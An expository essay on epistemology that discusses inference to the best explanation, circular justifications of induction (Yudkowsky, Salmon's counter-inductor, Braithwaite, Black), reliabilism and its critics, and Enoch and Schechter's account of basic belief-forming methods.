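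Peter Lipton, Samir Okasha and Timothy McGrew tried to keep inference to the best explanation without giving explanatory hypotheses extra probability beyond what Bayes' rule assigns. Lipton used "lovely" for an explanation that would, if true, provide a great deal of understanding, whether or not it is likely. They proposed that a lovelier hypothesis tends to have a higher prior or to make the evidence more probable, and Bayes' rule already uses both of these probabilities. Scientists often find it easier to judge loveliness than to estimate the probabilities directly. For example, thinking about how a cause would bring about its effect helps someone judge how probable the effect would be.

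Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, agrees that bonuses are unnecessary but thinks that this proposal loses what was distinctive about explanation. He accepts that other evidence can outweigh loveliness. For example, the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away, so they look almost the same size in the sky. A common cause would explain this match better than chance does, but astronomers have good reason to think the match is a coincidence.

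His main example is the rivalry between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which everything goes round the earth, and Copernicus's. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are each at their brightest, and so nearest to us, when they are opposite the sun in our sky. If the planets go round the sun, this has to happen, because a planet farther out than the earth is nearest to us when we pass between it and the sun. In Ptolemy's model, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre goes round the earth, and the model fits the observations only if each of these three planets goes round its small circle exactly in step with the sun. Kepler, among others, thought this counted in favour of Copernicus.

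Lange compares two versions of Ptolemy's model, one that leaves the speeds open and one that specifies the right speeds. Suppose an astronomer gives the open version a prior of 0.6 and Copernicus's model 0.3, and thinks that one in a thousand combinations of speeds would fit.

| Model | Prior | Probability it gives to the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ptolemy, speeds left open | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
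| Ptolemy, right speeds specified | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |

In both versions, the speeds have to match for no reason. This fault lowers the likelihood of one version but the prior of the other. Lange thinks a good account of explanation should treat the fault the same way in both, and that an account that doesn't has left explanation out.

The table suggests that this is less serious than Lange thinks. The two products have to be equal, because the version with the right speeds is what remains of the open version once we accept the evidence. The improbability moved from the likelihood to the prior in the same way when Hildebrand and Metcalf narrowed "there is some basic law" to "there is a law that makes all events alike". Lange grants that his opponents reach the right verdict about Copernicus but says they do so for the wrong reason. They can answer that there is only one reason, the improbability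 of the match, and that it appears in the likelihood or the prior depending on how we state the hypothesis.

His own proposal is more helpful. What we have learned about some explanations can give us reason to expect others of the same kind. Suppose that several people fall ill with the same unusual symptom, and doctors discover that they all ate the same tainted food. If a second group then falls ill in a similar way, this discovery makes it more likely that their illnesses also have a common cause. Suppose a doctor's credence is 0.5 that the second group's illnesses have a common cause, and 0.2 that the cause is a particular batch of fish. If the discovery about the first group raises the 0.5 to 0.7, and has no other bearing on the fish, her credence in the fish should rise in proportion, to 0.28. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but the fish hypothesis becomes more likely because it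 would explain the illnesses by a common cause.

On this account, no feature makes explanations better in every field. Francis Crick warned that simplicity is a useful guide in physics but often misleading in biology, because natural selection has to build on what already exists. If Copernicus was justified in preferring one cause with many effects, it was because people had already found many explanations of that kind.

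Lange uses the same idea to answer Earman and Roberts. Physicists have never managed to create or destroy any net electric charge. One theory is that a law makes this impossible, and another is that it simply never happens. Both theories describe the same events, but only the first explains the physicists' failures by the fact that success was impossible, and we already know of other failures explained this way. A mother who tries to share 22 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any will always fail, and so will anyone who tries to untie a trefoil knot without cutting the string. Lange suggests that such cases, in which mathematics rules out success, can give us a reason to believe that laws of nature rule things out too.

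Repeated failures give us some reason to think that something is impossible, though perhaps not much, because people also fail repeatedly at things that later turn out to be possible. Lange also assumes that the explanations we have found are a guide to those we haven't, so his account cannot help someone who doubts induction altogether. The comparison is weakest when it comes to the future. The mother can be sure that she will fail again tomorrow because she can prove that 3 doesn't divide 22, but nobody can prove anything like that about charge. A physicist who expects charge to be conserved tomorrow because a law forbids anything else still has to assume that the law will hold tomorrow.

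## Justifying a method by the world it describes

Asked why she assumes that laws will go on holding, the physicist will probably describe the world. Nature has been orderly wherever people have looked, and in an orderly world expecting more of the same is a good strategy. But she was asked to justify a way of reasoning, and her answer is a claim about the world that people learned by reasoning in that way. Hume rejected such answers as circular. Kelly's defence of simplicity avoids them because it doesn't need the world to be simple. Other writers accept the circularity and argue that some circular justifications are better than others.

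### From the rule to the world and back

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky goes round the circle openly. Asked why he believes that the sun will rise, he cites thousands of earlier sunrises. Asked why the future should resemble the past, he gives an answer in three steps:

1. He predicts by extending the simplest and most stable patterns he can find, because this rule has usually worked.
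2. If the universe is simple, he can see why the rule works. Unchanging laws produce lasting patterns, so someone who extends those patterns will usually be right.
3. He can also see why human brains use the rule. Natural selection would soon have removed brains that expected things to stop happening because they had happened often.

His evidence for a simple universe and for natural selection consists of observations he interpreted using the rule, so he is back at the first step.

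The first step gives an evidential reason for trusting the rule. The second and third explain why the rule has succeeded and why we habitually use it. Loops like this can be harmless. A galaxy's recession explains its red shift, and the red shift is evidence of the recession, but this circle is harmless because the astronomer has measured the shift. We likewise have a record of the rule's successes, which a simple universe would explain. But the record covers only the past, and Yudkowsky wants to know whether to trust the rule tomorrow.

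Natural selection doesn't close this gap, because it favours ways of thinking that have helped animals survive so far. Our ancestors would have left just as many descendants if they had expected patterns to hold until 2050 and then reverse.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to answer a sceptic without assuming anything. He thinks a listener must already reason in some way before any argument can reach them, so no argument could persuade a rock. But he rejects treating any assumption as beyond examination. When he examines his own brain, he also finds reasons to distrust it, since it evolved for life on the savannah and not for mathematics. It makes a thunder god seem a simpler cause of lightning than Maxwell's equations, and people who noticed this looked for better measures of simplicity. So a person who uses their reasoning to examine itself may end up with a different rule.

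### The sheet of paper

Yudkowsky contrasts his loop with a sheet of paper with two sentences written on it. The first is "Everything on this sheet of paper is true", and the second gives the mass of a helium atom as 20 grams, when it is really about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ grams. Anyone who believes the first sentence has to believe the second, and the first also applies to itself.

He thinks we reject the sheet when we ask how believing it could lead anyone to the truth. Helium had no influence on what the writer put down, so the figure could be right only by a miraculous coincidence. If this method worked, people could draw an accurate map of the universe in a living room with the blinds closed. There is a better causal explanation for why brains would get things right, because food, weather and predators acted on our ancestors, and those who misjudged them tended to die.

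A believer in the sheet could add a third sentence saying that the writer had first weighed a helium atom. The sheet would then include its own causal story, but someone who consulted only the sheet could still never find a reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Bible suggests that the story would need to be checked against evidence from outside the sheet. He would take a book's claim to come from God more seriously if the book had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and he counts the book's mistakes on other subjects against that claim. He treats his own rule the same way: if the future stopped resembling the past and he somehow survived, he would have to question the rule.

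These are good reasons to prefer the loop, but they don't come from outside it. We think weighing things is a better guide to their mass than writing sentences about them because weighing has worked well. Yudkowsky grants that he uses his current mind to make the comparison. He also raises the worry that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after making all their beliefs cohere. He answers that our minds came from natural selection and not from chance, but that belief is itself part of the loop.

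### Expecting a change of luck

Yudkowsky says some possible minds would think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. If asked why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they would answer that its past failures make it more likely to work next time.

Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, states a rule of this kind precisely. If most of the As that people have examined, in a wide variety of conditions, have not been B, infer that the next A will probably be B. A woman who follows this rule, whom we can call a counter-inductor, meets many dark-eyed Italians and expects the next one to have light eyes. Suppose that she has watched the same 10,000 sunrises as the man who counts them. Every morning after the first, she predicted that the sun would not rise, and she has been wrong 9,999 times. She can still defend her rule:

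- Most uses of my rule so far have failed.
- So the next use of my rule will probably succeed.

The man can defend his rule by saying that most uses of it have succeeded, so the next one probably will. Both premises are true, and each conclusion follows by the speaker's own rule. As Salmon points out, the two premises describe the same facts, because whenever one rule succeeds the other fails.

If the counter-inductor's predictions start coming true and go on doing so until most of them have been right, then by her rule she should expect the next one to fail. She can therefore defend the rule only while its record is bad, whereas the man needs a good record to defend his. This makes her position very odd, but it counts against her only if a good record is a reason to trust a rule, which she denies.

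The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply on the man's behalf. Justification has to start from the beliefs and habits of inference that people already have, so they may trust a habit until they find a specific reason to doubt it. Counter-induction has led to countless false conclusions, which is reason enough to doubt it. But the counter-inductor can accept the same principle and start from her own habits, and she counts those false conclusions in counter-induction's favor. The principle therefore permits us to keep using induction but gives her no reason to adopt it.

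### Two kinds of circular argument

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished two ways of arguing in a circle. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, as when someone relies on "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" to prove a sentence on the sheet. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The man and the counter-inductor both defend their rules with arguments that are rule-circular but not premise-circular.

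A rule-circular argument can't establish a rule from scratch. Salmon shows this with the fallacy of affirming the consequent, the inference from "if *p* then *q*" and *q* to *p*. The premises "If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black" and "Coal is black" are both true, and applying the fallacy to them gives the conclusion that affirming the consequent is valid. Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who looks into his ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and sees that it does and that science is about to go badly wrong.

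Such an argument also can't win over someone who doesn't already follow the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recalls a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts *p*, accepts that *p* implies *q*, and refuses to conclude *q*. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if *p* is true and implies *q* then *q* is true, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. The inference he refuses is modus ponens, and people can't justify it without using it, so induction is no worse off here than deduction. Replacing rules of induction with probabilities doesn't help either. John Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, holds that all the standard justifications for treating support as probability are also circular.

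A rule-circular argument can still work as a check. Suppose a woman who has relied on induction all her life reviews her predictions and finds that 95 per cent came true when she had thousands of cases, but only 60 per cent when she had three. She has learned by induction to trust some inductions more than others. Max Black argued in the 1950s that such arguments can raise our confidence in a rule we already have some reason to trust. They can also lower it. If nearly all her predictions had failed, she would have had to distrust induction by her own rule. Salmon was not convinced that Black had found a satisfactory starting point. David Papineau, who thinks the inductive argument for induction is legitimate, concedes that it is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already reason inductively check that their beliefs are consistent.

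Bostrom (1996), in *What we should say to the Skeptic*, holds that an argument can be good without persuading. In his dialogue, a dogmatist advises a sceptic to be rational because it is rational for him to expect to benefit from it. The sceptic answers that one could recommend irrationality in the same way, since it is irrational for him to expect to benefit from that. The dogmatist stands by his argument. Part of what people mean by "rational" is expecting nature to be as regular as experience allows, so anyone who refuses to expect this is irrational, whether or not he minds. P. F. Strawson had said something similar in 1952, but he added that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question about the universe. The definition therefore lets us call someone irrational for expecting the sun not to rise, but it doesn't show that the sun will rise.

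### When justification depends on the territory

James Van Cleve defends rule-circular arguments in another way. He thinks people don't have to know that a rule is reliable before they use it. As long as induction is in fact reliable, someone who applies it to its own track record can form a justified belief that it is reliable.

His reply depends on a general view about justification. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what the believer could discover by reflection, such as her experiences, memories and reasons. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts she could not discover by reflection. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. His central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), was that a belief is justified if the process that produced it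 yields mostly true beliefs. Seeing, remembering and reasoning carefully do this, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation do not. Goldman left the required proportion vague, though it has to be well over half.

If Goldman is right, the territory affects whether a belief is justified as well as whether it is true. On the common account it affects only truth, and justification depends on the evidence and reasons the believer has. For Goldman, the man who has counted 10,000 sunrises is justified in expecting another if extending patterns mostly leads to true beliefs in the world he lives in. He doesn't need to know that it does, or why. The counter-inductor is not justified in such a world, however well she defends herself, but in a world where patterns usually reversed, she would be justified instead of him.

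Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, explains how reliabilism answers a sceptic who claims that nobody could have justified beliefs about the external world, whatever it is like. If reliabilism is true and the world is roughly as we think, many of our beliefs are justified, so the sceptic is wrong to call this impossible. People often object that we can't tell whether our methods are reliable. Beddor replies that our belief in their reliability also comes from some process, perhaps one that draws on our memory of how they have performed, and that if this process is reliable, the belief is justified too. He admits that this won't convince the sceptic.

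The answer is sound but conditional. The counter-inductor can say just as correctly that *if* her rule is reliable, her beliefs are justified. She and the inductor cannot both be right about which rule is reliable, and we decide between them by looking at the record and extrapolating from it.

Judging a method by its reliability also raises a problem about which predictions to count. If only predictions up to today count, the man's expectation may be justified, but he can't infer anything about tomorrow from that. If later predictions count too, whether he is justified today depends partly on what happens on future mornings.

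Whether a method is reliable also depends on how we describe it. A farmer fed Russell's chicken for 100 days and killed it on the next. The chicken expected food every morning after the first and was right 99 times out of 100. If its method was "expect what has always happened", the method was highly reliable and its last expectation was justified, though false. If its method was "expect food on the morning after the hundredth feeding", and the farmer always kills his birds on that morning, the method always fails. Critics call this the generality problem, and Beddor counts it among the main challenges to reliabilism.

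Internalists complain that reliabilists give the wrong verdict on two sorts of people. The first is like Norman, whom Laurence BonJour described in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One morning a hunch convinces him that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe this, since he has no reason to trust the hunch, yet the belief comes from a reliable process. The second sort is the victim of a demon. Beddor calls her Renée, and the demon gives her experiences just like ours, but of coffee cups and dogs that don't exist. Her senses are unreliable, but most people feel that she is as justified as we are. Similarly, two people who remember the same 10,000 sunrises reason equally well, even if one lives in a world with lasting laws and the other in a world where every pattern breaks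 down tonight.

Some externalists answer that Renée's beliefs are blameless without being justified. Similarly, a driver breaks the limit by doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone, but nobody would blame him if his speedometer had just broken and showed 59. Beddor doubts that this answer is enough. When Renée seems to be sipping coffee, it would be wrong for her to deny that she is or to suspend judgement, so she is believing as she should.

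Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes that have proved reliable or unreliable in the actual world, and judge beliefs by these lists. Perception is on the good list, which would explain why we approve of Renée. Norman's clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception. This plausibly explains our reactions, but people base the lists on past performance, so they already need induction to make them.

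### Which methods may we start from?

Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, ask why we are justified in using our basic methods, a question that arises for internalists and externalists alike. A method is basic if we use it to support other methods and have no other method to support it with. Likely examples are modus ponens, inference to the best explanation, perception and memory. Saying that justification has to stop somewhere doesn't explain why it may stop at these methods but not at wishful thinking or inference to the third worst explanation. We can't require people to have a justified belief that their basic methods are reliable, because young children reason well without one, and anyone who had one would have needed some method to reach it.

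Enoch and Schechter begin with projects that a person rationally ought to pursue, such as making sense of the world around her, deciding what to do and planning for the future. They propose that she is justified in using a method as basic if, for some such project,

1. she can succeed in the project by using the method, and
2. she cannot succeed in it if the method is ineffective.

A thinker succeeds in a project if she achieves enough of its aims to make it worthwhile. Whether she "can" succeed depends on her abilities in circumstances not too remote from her own, so it doesn't matter that in some distant possible world mystical contemplation would instantly make everything clear. Suppose she plans to carry an umbrella if it rains. When she sees rain, she has to infer by modus ponens that she should now take the umbrella. If such inferences kept going wrong, she could not plan for anything,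 so she may use modus ponens without first showing that it is reliable.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction by comparing its user to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a trail with his stick. The man doesn't know whether the trail leads to safety or over a cliff, but he follows it because if anything can save him, this can. Reichenbach argued similarly that if any method of prediction will succeed in the very long run, induction will. He concluded only that it is reasonable to use induction, not that its conclusions are likely to be true.

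Enoch and Schechter want the stronger result, that the beliefs themselves are justified. An obvious objection is that they have given only a practical reason, like an offer of money for believing something. They reply that a basic method is more than useful, because the thinker needs it for a project she is not free to abandon. They add that she does not have to reason from the two conditions herself. The conditions are a philosopher's account of why she may rely on the method. Even so, our need to understand the world doesn't make our best explanations any truer, just as the blind man's need doesn't make the trail any safer. Only the first condition connects the method with the truth, since nobody succeeds in explaining the world if most of her explanations are badly wrong.

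The first condition also decides the case of the counter-inductor. Enoch and Schechter imagine a community whose thinking rests on counter-induction, so that its members have nothing else to turn to if it fails. The members seem to meet the second condition, but Enoch and Schechter say they fail the first, because counter-induction can't bring them success, and describe them as extremely unlucky. This makes the account externalist, as Enoch and Schechter acknowledge, and they reluctantly accept that a demon's victim may not be justified in using the methods that we are justified in using. They had hoped to explain the kind of justification that goes with being a responsible thinker. But the counter-inductors, like the blind man, are following the only trail they can feel, and they fail the first condition because their world doesn't suit their method.

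The problem with Reichenbach's argument is that it supports infinitely many other rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter allow close relatives of our methods. They ask critics for a method that is near enough to ours to succeed and yet too crazy to accept, and they doubt one exists. One candidate might be to infer the best explanation until the end of 2050 and the third worst from then on. Someone who used this method and died in 2049 would have understood the world as well as someone who always inferred the best explanation. Enoch and Schechter could reply that this isn't a genuine method, but they rely on an intuitive notion of a genuine method without defining it, and Goodman's "grue" shows how hard it would be to find a definition.

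Their account gives a reason for treating some rule-circular arguments better than others. One such argument is that inference to the best explanation is reliable, because science uses it and science's great success would otherwise be a mystery. That argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. A person usually needs a reason to trust a non-basic method before she uses it, so she can't get that reason from an argument that uses the method. An astrologer who tests astrology by casting a horoscope gains nothing. But a person can use a basic method that meets the two conditions without a prior reason, and she may then learn something from the argument that she didn't already have to believe. On this view, Yudkowsky may use his circular argument, provided that people can succeed in a world like ours by extending simple patterns. The counter-inductor can't become justified by using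 hers, because in such a world the sun keeps rising when she predicts it won't.
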